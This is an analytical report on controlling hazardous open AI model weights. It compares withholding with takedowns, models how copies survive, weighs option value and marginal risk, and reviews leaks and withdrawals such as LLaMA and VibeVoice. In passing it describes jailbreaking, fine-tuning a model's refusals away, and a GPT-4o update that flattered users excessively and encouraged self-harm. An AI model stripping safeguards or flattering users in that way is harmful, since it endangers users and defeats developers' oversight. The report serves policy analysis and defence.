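# Hazardous AI model weights: takedown after publication compared with withholding before release

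## How model weights reach the public and where they can be stopped

An AI model that produces text, computer code or images consists mainly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, the developer's computers run the model on one example after another and adjust the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has those files can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the files takes only a large disk and a good internet connection.

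OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and let customers use the models over the internet. These are hosted models, which the provider can change or switch off. Other companies, many of the leading ones Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", which is not quite right because the developers usually withhold the training data and training code.

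If a model could help people do serious harm, someone can act either before its weights become public or afterwards. Withholding means that the developer keeps the weights private from the start or gives them only to approved recipients. Suppression means removing or blocking copies after they become public, whether the developer published the weights on purpose or lost them to theft. Withholding restricts everyone, including researchers and small firms that would have used the model well. Suppression lets that use begin but relies on someone being able to limit the damage later.

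### What a copy gives its owner

The provider of a hosted model can see users' requests and the model's answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, lists what this allows the provider to do: cap usage, spot odd patterns, investigate abuse, close accounts, improve the safeguards or discontinue the model. The provider can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Its owner can run it offline, without an account, for as long as the hardware lasts, and can pass it on.

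Users of hosted models also get around safeguards, either by wording requests to evade them ("jailbreaking") or, where the provider offers further training, by training the model not to refuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted this in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights, though it found far fewer safeguards on open-weight models overall. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates a developer's ability to mitigate misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for a closed model and "almost none" for an open-weight one.

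Many owners of downloaded weights also want the developer to lose control of them. As the UN panel notes, sensitive data can stay on local machines and the producer cannot revoke access, which matters to a country that would rather not depend on a foreign company. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that distributes models, was investigating a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, and the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Any method of making open weights revocable would also remove this independence.

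### How people alter a model

A derivative is a model made by altering another. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on new examples, shifting its weights slightly. This takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. Fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language or the style of legal drafting, and it can also remove the model's refusals, since these come from training too. Some developers build in defenses against such retraining, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) reported that a few dozen training examples were enough to undo them in minutes.

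A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that changes what a larger model produces. Its maker leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction, which the software adds when the model runs. Weights are stored in large tables, and a table of 4,000 rows by 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. A LoRA can correct the whole table with two much smaller ones, for example 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which multiply out to the full size but hold only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. A LoRA does nothing without the model it corrects, but it is easy to send, and a website can offer it without storing the larger model.

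Compression makes a model smaller. Quantization stores each weight with less precision. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory at 16 bits per weight and 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. Pruning removes some of the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one. All three methods can somewhat reduce quality.

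*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, who leave the weights as they are, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of a model developer. In its account, the interaction between these groups matters most. One competent team can strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without knowing how to modify a model themselves.

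### The route of one file

Z.ai, which wrote that framework with the Chinese non-profit-style enterprise Concordia AI, announced GLM-5.3, a model with 753 billion weights, on August 14, 2026. It said it would wait two weeks to publish the weights because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. At that point Z.ai had full control. It could have permanently kept the weights private and offered the model only as a hosted service, and a government with the legal power to do so could have ordered it to. The remaining risk at this stage is theft or a leak, and a Meta language model did leak in 2023. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights up to December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centers could hold off the best-equipped attackers.

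The file was then uploaded to Hugging Face, a model hub where people share, find and download models. Civitai, best known for image models, is another hub. In early September, the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads over the past month. This isn't a count of people, since one machine may download a model many times. But if only one download in a hundred gave a different person or group a complete copy, there would be about 4,000 copies.

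Either Hugging Face or Z.ai could delete the page. New visitors could then no longer download the file there, but everyone who already had it would keep it. Bengio and colleagues still consider removal from a hub a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks that halting downloads "can still slow proliferation". Both are expert judgments without a measured effect.

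Other people then post copies of the model elsewhere, known as mirrors, and publish derivatives of it. The GLM-5.3 page already listed 37 compressed versions and three models with further training. Deleting the original would leave those forty in place until somebody dealt with each of them. A tool that looks for exact copies will miss them, because compression changes the contents of the file. Researchers have methods for working out which model a derivative came from, but a determined uploader can defeat them with some effort. Each hub also makes its own decisions, so if Hugging Face removes a model, GitHub and the Chinese hub ModelScope need not follow. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on the use of an original model do not reliably carry over to uploaded derivatives.

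Peer-to-peer sharing doesn't depend on a hub. In a torrent, each person who downloads the file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The French company Mistral AI chose to release its model Mixtral 8x7b this way in 2023. Search engines and torrent indexes can drop the links, and internet providers can block the index sites. This makes the file harder to find, but it stays available as long as a few people keep sharing it. No technical measure can remove a copy from a private disk. A law against possessing or using the file might still apply, but it could be enforced only if someone discovered the copy or its use.

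A copy of the weights often becomes visible to outside companies again when its owner wants to run it. At 16 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 fills about 1.5 terabytes. Llama 3.1 405B is a little over half that size, and Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the graphics chips alone for running it would cost at least $200,000. Many users will therefore rent machines from a cloud company or pay a hosting firm that runs open-weight models for its customers. These companies, like hubs and payment processors, are chokepoints, meaning companies or services that many users depend on and that can refuse service. NTIA noted that a model's size and use affect how well a takedown request works, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers. A cloud company's refusal cuts off only its own customers and doesn't stop anyone from running a distilled model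 small enough for a personal computer.

### Between withholding and publishing

Many decisions fall between withholding a model's weights and publishing them immediately. In a staged release, the developer opens access to larger and larger groups and watches what happens at each step. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal model of release decisions, cites OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 as the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. Z.ai similarly had selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened wider hosted access, and released the weights last.

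Until the weights are published, a staged release is a form of withholding because the developer can still stop; after that, only suppression is left. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limit with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organizations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's two-week limit is also short, given an estimate cited by NTIA that substantial research into a system's social and technical effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Security partners can find and repair some flaws in two weeks, but slower kinds of harm will barely show up in that time.

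A gated download requires an application, an identity check or the acceptance of terms. It gives a provider less control than hosting the model does, because each approved person receives a complete copy, and if one of them posts it online, the gate no longer restricts access. Its effectiveness therefore depends on who is approved and how many people that includes. A gate that only requires visitors to accept terms will not keep out anyone who is prepared to lie.

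Even a developer whose weights never leak cannot withhold a capability forever, because others are building models too. The catch-up time is the time between a model being withheld and someone else publishing an equally capable one, and it can differ by skill. Judging by Z.ai's own tests of GLM-5.3, open weights had caught up with two hosted models by August 2026 at finding known vulnerabilities, but not at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures the first skill, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which measures the second, it scored 54.4, compared with 78.0 for Fable 5 and 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

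### Two kinds of danger

The value of partial control depends on the type of danger. A threshold hazard is one that a single capable user with a single copy can bring about. The usual example is help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. For a threshold hazard, a takedown that eliminates 99 out of 100 copies may leave most of the danger in place. It still has some value, because fewer copies make it less likely that one reaches a person both able and willing to cause harm.

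With a volume hazard, total harm grows with the number of users. Sexual images of real people made without their consent are an example. Each image harms someone, and the problem is large because many people can make them easily. If hubs drive away nine tenths of these users, they may prevent about nine tenths of the harm, unless the remaining users each make far more images than those who left. Cyberattacks, the concern with GLM-5.3, are partly a volume hazard, because many mediocre attackers add to the damage, but one skilled attacker can also do great damage alone.

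### The agreed starting point

There is little dispute that published weights cannot be recalled. Bengio and colleagues state this, and add that nobody can roll back all existing copies. NTIA took the same view two years earlier, saying that developers cannot withdraw access to weights they have published and that people who have downloaded a model can keep sharing it after a hub removes it. It concluded that restrictions work best on models that are not yet widely available. Z.ai, whose business includes publishing weights, conceded when it announced GLM-5.3 that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

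None of this rules out partial control, and both official reports leave room for it, one at the hubs and the other at the data centers. GitHub went further in a comment that NTIA quotes, arguing that even material anyone can access is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when people discover it, which depends largely on online platforms. GitHub is such a platform and was arguing against government restrictions at the time, so it had an interest in this answer, but the claim can be tested. If nobody can recall every copy, the remaining questions are what partial control is possible and whether it is worth having.

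## What theory says about copying, delay and irreversible decisions

A takedown recalls a model completely only if nobody who downloaded the file ever shares it again. Suppose that N people have downloaded the weights and that each of them, independently of the others, re-shares the file with probability p. One person keeps it private with probability 1 − p, and all N of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one person re-shares the file is therefore:

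1 − (1 − p)^N

If p = 0.001, one downloader in a thousand re-shares the model. After 50 downloads, the chance that a copy survives is about 5 percent, so if a developer quickly notices a mistaken upload and takes it down, probably no one will re-share it. The developer of a popular model has much less time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. At that rate, about 4,200 downloads an hour, the chance that a copy survives reaches about 98.5 percent after one hour. The paper contrasts this model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm.

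The result depends on the expected number of people who re-share, which is N times p. The chance of survival reaches 50 percent when that number is about 0.7 and 95 percent when it is about 3. If only one downloader in ten thousand re-shares, gpt-oss-120b reaches a 95 percent chance of survival after about seven hours instead of 43 minutes. The value of p is a guess and is probably lower for a huge file than for a small one.

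### How far to trust the formula

Download counts are a poor measure of N. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, by default a small one containing the model's settings. A visitor can therefore add to the count without downloading the rest of the repository, which is 196 gigabytes on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that the figures are "not deduplicated by user", so an automated system that requests the model every morning adds to the count each time. Hugging Face sells large customers anonymized logs that would give a better estimate. The table shows how much this matters at 3 million counted downloads a month and p = 0.001.

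| Time online | Chance of survival if every download is a different person | Chance if one download in 100 is a different person with a full copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 98.5% | 4% |
| 1 day | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 week | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Even a hundredfold overcount gives the developer only a few extra days.

The assumption of independence matters more. Downloaders read the same news and may face the same legal threats. Suppose there is an even chance that a threat of prosecution deters everyone and an even chance that the publicity doubles p to 0.002. The average p is still 0.001, but the chance of survival after 4,200 downloads drops from 98.5 percent to about 50 percent. Differences between people raise the chance of survival, because one committed archivist is enough, however cautious everyone else is. A threat would also have to deter people in every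 country where the file was downloaded.

The formula counts only the first re-share, and a hub can remove that copy too. At p = 0.001, if the hub is quick enough to remove each new upload after 500 downloads, each upload leads to an average of 0.5 more, and public copies tend to die out. If removal is slower and each upload gets 2,000 downloads, each leads to an average of two more, and the copies multiply. Fast, repeated removal could therefore keep most people from finding a model, although anyone with a private copy can upload it again.

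In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues came to a similar view of copied digital content in general. They studied file-sharing networks, copied discs and shared passwords. They expected such sharing to keep suffering setbacks but doubted that anyone could end it. They called this speculation. It also concerned files that anyone with a computer could use, and the largest models cannot be used so widely.

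### Withholding and takedowns over 60 months

Takedowns can reduce harm even when copies survive, and withholding may achieve little if someone else soon publishes an equally capable model. A simple calculation compares the two on the same scale, using only figures assumed for illustration.

A published model causes one unit of harm a month for 60 months if nobody intervenes. If its developer withholds it instead, another developer publishes an equally capable model after 6 months, and that model causes the same harm. This catch-up time is the low end of the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite for 2025 models. Takedowns halve a model's use where hubs and other companies carry them out.

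| Strategy | Harm avoided, volume hazard | Harm avoided, threshold hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | 6 | 6 |
| Takedowns of this model only | 3 | about 0 |
| Takedowns of every equivalent model | 30 | about 0 |

For a volume hazard, withholding prevents all the harm for 6 months and none after that. Takedowns of this model alone prevent half the harm for the same 6 months, after which users can switch to the new model. If takedowns also cover the new model and every later equivalent, they prevent half the harm for all 60 months.

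More generally, let T be the catch-up time in months, H the whole period in months and f the share of use that takedowns prevent. Withholding avoids T units, takedowns of one model avoid f × T, and broad takedowns, which cover all equivalent models, avoid f × H. Broad takedowns therefore avoid more use than withholding whenever f is larger than T/H, which is 10 percent here. If the catch-up time were 30 months, broad takedowns that halved use would avoid the same amount as withholding. A government could also combine the two, with 6 months of withholding followed by 54 months of broad takedowns, and avoid 33 units.

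The figure of 30 depends on the most demanding assumption in the table. Hubs would have to find and remove every equivalent model and its derivatives for five years, including models from developers who object, and users would have to give up instead of moving to a hub that doesn't take part. If enforcement faded after the first year, the figure would be 6.

Withholding avoids 6 units of harm only if the weights don't leak and nobody misuses the model while it is hosted. A leak after 3 months would cut the figure to 3. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out what people do with the delay. If defenders used those months to repair software, and this reduced the harm in each later month by 10 percent, withholding would avoid another 5.4 units.

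The table's zeros for a threshold hazard depend on there being several people able and willing to cause the harm. If there are ten, and takedowns leave each with a 50 percent chance of finding a copy, the chance that at least one finds one is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 percent. This is the survival formula with attackers in place of downloaders. If there is only one such person, the takedowns halve the danger, as they do for a volume hazard. Suppression is therefore more useful against catastrophic misuse than the table suggests if attackers are very rare and no better than other people at finding hidden files.

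### Why waiting can be worth something

The calculation treats the monthly harm as known. In practice, a developer has to decide whether to publish before knowing how harmful the model will be, and can reverse only a decision to withhold.

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s in the context of land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered activities with uncertain environmental costs, such as building on wilderness that nobody can restore. They showed that uncertainty can lower the net benefit of such an activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, took the case of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option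 too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Publishing a model brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. It also causes harm of either 0 or 16 per period, with equal probability, and the developer will know which by the end of the first period. The average harm is 8, so publishing now is worth 2 per period, or 4 in total. A developer who waits gets nothing in the first period and publishes in the second only if the model turns out to be harmless, which gives an even chance of gaining 10. Waiting is therefore worth 5, so it is better than publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive expected value.

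A planner using the average harm would miss this. They would expect to publish in the second period whatever happened, for a gain of 2, and would see no reason to wait. The difference between 5 and 2 is the value of being able to use the new information, which economists call quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes it from the option value in research on investment, which is the net gain from being able to postpone, here 5 minus 4, or 1.

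Hosting can do better than either choice. If a hosted version brought the same benefits and harms, the developer would gain 2 on average in the first period and could then switch the model off if it proved harmful, for a total of 7. A real hosted model would lack some of the benefits, such as use on private machines.

A takedown makes publication partly reversible, and *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Suppose that the developer in the example publishes immediately and that, if the model proves harmful, takedowns halve its use in the second period. The benefits and the harm both fall by half, so the loss in that period is 3 instead of 6, and publishing now is worth 5.5, slightly more than waiting. For a threshold hazard, halving use cuts the benefits to 5 but leaves the harm at 16, so the loss grows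 to 11. Publishing now is then worth only 1.5, and waiting is clearly better. The prospect of effective takedowns can therefore justify earlier publication, but only where the harm depends on how many people use the model.

### What waiting gives up

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the rule that an investor should make an irreversible investment only once the loss from delay exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, waiting forgoes the 2 units of net benefit from the first period but provides information worth 3, so the developer should wait. If the benefits were 13 per period instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 10 and waiting only 6.5, so the developer should publish despite the risk.

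Delay can permanently forfeit some of these benefits. According to the essay on option value, delay often reduces total benefits gradually and sometimes misses an important opportunity. If a security team could have used a model to find a flaw before attackers did, receiving it after the attack is too late to prevent the damage. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and such work is less useful once the frontier has advanced. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but doing so doesn't fully reverse the effects of the delay on everyone else.

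The argument for waiting also depends on new information arriving in the meantime. If nothing can resolve the ignorance, there is "nothing to be gained by delay", according to OECD's *Quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) explains that the original result assumes information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds on the land. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, yields new information. It finds that the argument for waiting can then disappear.

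Model weights fall between these cases. Outside researchers find flaws and uses that the developer did not think of, and some of that work requires the weights. But the developer can learn much about misuse before publication by trying to strip the safeguards from its own model or watching how people use a hosted version. Publication is also a poor way to learn about misuse, since the developer can no longer see how people use the model. A delay without a plan for tests or monitoring is therefore hard to defend on option-value grounds.

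Competition weakens the argument further. If another developer will publish an equally capable model in the second period regardless, the first developer's choice no longer affects the harm in that period. Waiting then only gives up the first period's expected gain of 2. Waiting has option value only until the rival catches up, unless the rival can be persuaded to wait as well.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the evidence of unacceptable risk meets a minimum level of confidence, so speculative estimates of harm should count for less. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result gives a reason to wait when confidence is low, if the action is irreversible and better evidence is on the way, because waiting is most valuable then. But it doesn't support withholding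 a model indefinitely. Once waiting stops improving the evidence, the decision has to rest on the harms and benefits as they then appear.

### Harm compared with what already exists

The expected harm from publishing a model also depends on what people could do without it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to the harm already possible with existing models and other technology. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk the critical question for open models and found little evidence about it at the time. In the 60-month calculation, the marginal harm of publishing is 6 units, not 60, because an equivalent model would cause the other 54 anyway. If an equivalent model is already public, the marginal harm is close to zero and withholding prevents almost no harm.

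Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, and then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. The analyst next presents evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily new defenses could deal with it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied this procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this didn't make those studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show added risk.

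In February 2024, they also worked through two cases, one of which was automated searches for software vulnerabilities. They judged the marginal risk there to be low because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. Two and a half years later, Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's ability in this area, so an assessment of marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

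Kapoor and colleagues' other case was sexual images of real people made without consent, where they found considerable marginal risk. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but open models let people without expertise make them of a specific person. They thought it generally infeasible to stop the general models from spreading, since many image models run on a phone or laptop. But they thought it feasible and justified to act against the distribution of derivatives made to produce such images. Taking down those derivatives can thus reduce harm even when the original model stays online, as long as making a new one takes more skill or effort than downloading one.

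Comparisons between an open-weight model and existing tools should use the most dangerous version of the model that someone could make. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training. A model that adds little in its original form may add a great deal once someone has removed its refusals and trained it on attack techniques. They would still reserve the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and use lighter checks for those well below.

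Marginal risk is less reliable as a rule for a long series of releases. Suppose each new model raises total risk by 5 percent over the one before, and developers consider a 5 percent increase acceptable. After ten releases, total risk has risen by 63 percent, although every release passed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk. The third release would exceed a fixed limit of 15 percent above the starting point.

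Which of these results a developer gets depends on its choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. Under their policies, several companies may also weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI. Two companies with such rules could each cite the other's last release to justify their own next one.

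*Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects this reasoning as a version of "everyone else is doing it" and as an obstacle to cooperation. Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it does not weigh the benefits of publishing or what is lost by not publishing.

Marginal risk correctly describes what one developer can change by acting alone. If ten developers are about to publish equivalent models, one that holds back alone prevents almost no harm. An agreement among all ten, or a government with authority over them, could prevent much more. The same is true of takedowns, which is why removing one model avoided 3 units in the calculation and removing every equivalent avoided 30.

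## What happened to models that were withdrawn or leaked

The survival formula depends on a guess at how many downloaders will reshare a file. Past leaks and withdrawals give a rough idea of how soon that happens. In the best-documented leak, Meta tried to restrict its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in 2023 and lost control of it in about a week. In three later cases, Microsoft published a model on purpose and then took it down.

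### LLaMA: a week behind a gate

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organizations could apply for the files if they accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to Thursday evening, which would be March 2, while CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to Friday.

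Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, said in an interview on March 6 that his torrent download of LLaMA was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the person who leaked the model, and it still worked. He used it to download LLaMA from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second and was trying it out within about half an hour.

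Presser then publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He spent 90 minutes copying the whole model to Cloudflare, an internet company whose storage service doesn't charge for downloads, and changed his download script to fetch the files from there. With most providers, distributing files this large to many people would have cost thousands of dollars. His announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model.

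Meta quickly disabled the link once it was public, but the torrent was already spreading, so this removed only the fastest source. Presser thought Meta could probably identify the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with its list of approved recipients, though doing so would not reverse the leak.

Other users put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. In the week after the leak, Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had shared one of these requests and warned users against uploading the weights. The repository targeted by the request was offline, but anyone could still get the model by torrent.

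### The notice to GitHub

Meta's best-known takedown request came later, on March 20, when a contractor wrote to GitHub on its behalf. Meta (2023) listed only the address of Presser's repository, llama-dl, but alleged that most of its forks, which are linked copies made by other users, infringed Meta's rights to the same extent. Because the original and its forks totaled more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403.

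The 403 repositories removed were Presser's and its 402 forks. They offered a script for downloading LLaMA, while the weights themselves were at Cloudflare. Removing the repositories made LLaMA less convenient to get but deleted no copy of the weights.

The removal was also temporary, because the repository's owner filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material, and GitHub restored it. Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarizes reporting by Business Insider. Under US copyright law, GitHub waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice and then restores the content unless the copyright owner has gone to court, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. If the uploader objects, a notice without a lawsuit therefore keeps the material off GitHub for a few weeks at most.

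### What people built in the meantime

By the time Meta wrote to GitHub, people had already adapted LLaMA several times. A Google researcher listed the main steps in an internal memo. The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

- On March 12, nine days after the date the memo gives for the leak, a developer had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, though too slowly to be practical.
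- On March 13, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a derivative trained to follow instructions. Another developer's software let people do similar training within hours on a single consumer graphics card.
- On March 18, a developer used quantization to run LLaMA at a usable speed on a MacBook, without a separate graphics chip.
- On March 19, researchers from several universities released Vicuna, a chatbot derived from LLaMA that had cost about $300 to train.

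The memo's author argued that Google should publish more of its own models. Patel and Ahmad disagreed, but their disagreement doesn't affect the sequence of events. A takedown after 17 days would have had to cover the original model, the compressed versions, the derivatives and the LoRAs. On March 28, Cerebras also released language models it had trained from scratch. According to the memo, open developers no longer depended on LLaMA after that, so even a complete recall would have left them with other models to work on.

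Meta's legal position did influence some people. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The team had a reputation and an institution to protect, whereas prosecuting individuals was impractical, according to the memo. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. A drawback of partial suppression is that the people it deters most easily are often those a developer has least reason to worry about.

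There was little sign of serious harm in the first three months, though spam or fraud written with LLaMA could easily have gone unnoticed. On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to criticize the release. The misuse they cited was mild. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. The senators also mentioned that Stanford had taken Alpaca's public chatbot offline because it gave incorrect and troubling answers.

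The senators also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, which would help to estimate p in the survival formula. If Meta had approved 1,000 people, for example, one leaker in the first week would mean a rate of 0.001 per person for that week. At the same rate, a gated release to 20 people would have had about a 2 percent chance of leaking in its first week.

Meta stood by its approach of sharing models with researchers, and it later released most of its Llama models for anyone to download. After that, it had much less reason to try to remove copies of the first one.

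### Three withdrawals by Microsoft

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a language model they described as among the best open ones, and deleted it a few hours later. The team apologized on April 16, saying it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024). Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* reported that the team planned to run the test and release the model again.

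404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded WizardLM-2 and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face within those few hours. The model's Discord channel also seems to have contained a link to a list of mirrors. Microsoft had therefore lost control of the model before most people could have heard of it. But Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had missed a safety test, not because it had failed one, so users had no particular reason to think they were spreading something dangerous.

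The stated reason for the second withdrawal was misuse. VibeVoice is a family of models that turns text into speech, including long conversations between up to four speakers. Microsoft released it on August 25, 2025, and released the weights of the largest version, which has 7 billion parameters, a day later. On September 4, Microsoft deleted the large model from Hugging Face and the code from GitHub. *VibeVoice* (2025), which describes a software package made from the saved code, records that someone uploaded backups of both the same day.

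Microsoft explained the takedown on September 5, saying it had found people using the tool in ways that did not match its intended purpose. It didn't specify what they had done, though its documentation lists impersonation, fraud and disinformation as risks. The backup's maker copied a version of the statement in which Microsoft said it had disabled the repository until it was confident that such use was no longer possible. In the version now in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), which has the same date, Microsoft says only that it removed the code and gives no condition for restoring it.

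Accounts differ on whether the large model was first backed up before or after Microsoft removed it. *vibevoice-models*, the description of a later mirror, dates the first backup to one day before the removal. The package description and the community's news log both put the removal first, on September 4, and the later date probably comes from Microsoft's statement. Either way, the two events were no more than about a day apart.

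Copies of Microsoft's withdrawn VibeVoice model have remained available, and people have developed them further. A group that maintains the saved code, vibevoice-community (2025), added tools for training the model on a new language or voice. Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, a conversion of the large model for use with other software, was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, eleven months after the withdrawal. The training tools make the model easier to adapt than it was when Microsoft published it, which is a step backward for anyone worried about voice impersonation.

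However, Microsoft left a smaller VibeVoice model on Hugging Face. It has 1.5 billion weights and can also produce conversations between four speakers. In 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on the site showed about 35,000 downloads of the model in a month. People could still run it using code the community had saved.

Microsoft handled a later model in the family differently. In December 2025 it released a small real-time speech model with only preset voices because, as vibevoice-community noted, Microsoft had removed the part used for cloning a voice. This small-scale withholding applied from the first day to everyone who downloaded the model, though a skilled developer might find a way to restore voice cloning.

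The third case is more recent and less clear. Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a model with 4 billion weights for making and editing images, on July 22, 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). At least one official page, Microsoft's *Mage-Flow-Base*, was still online on July 28. In *Mage-Flow*, a user called M-vdBerg reports saving a copy on or around July 30, before Microsoft took the model down, so the removal probably came at least eight days after the release.

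People had copied Microsoft's Mage-Flow models well before the official pages disappeared from Hugging Face, without intending to preserve them. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, for example, is a repackaged version for a popular image-making program. When the pages disappeared, users shared mirrors, and compressed versions remained available, according to Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*. The article gives no reason for the removal, so the case is useful evidence about how quickly copies spread, but not about how people treat a model they know to be hazardous.

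M-vdBerg's page describes the mirrored files as identical to Microsoft's, but the line that should identify the exact official version still contains the template's placeholder text. Users therefore have to trust a stranger's word that the model is unaltered. This weakness of mirrors may discourage a cautious company more than someone who wants to make abusive images.

### Removals that may have held

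There doesn't seem to be a documented case of every public copy of a model disappearing after thousands of people had downloaded it. Such a case would be strong evidence that suppression can work. A few cases come closer to this than LLaMA or VibeVoice did.

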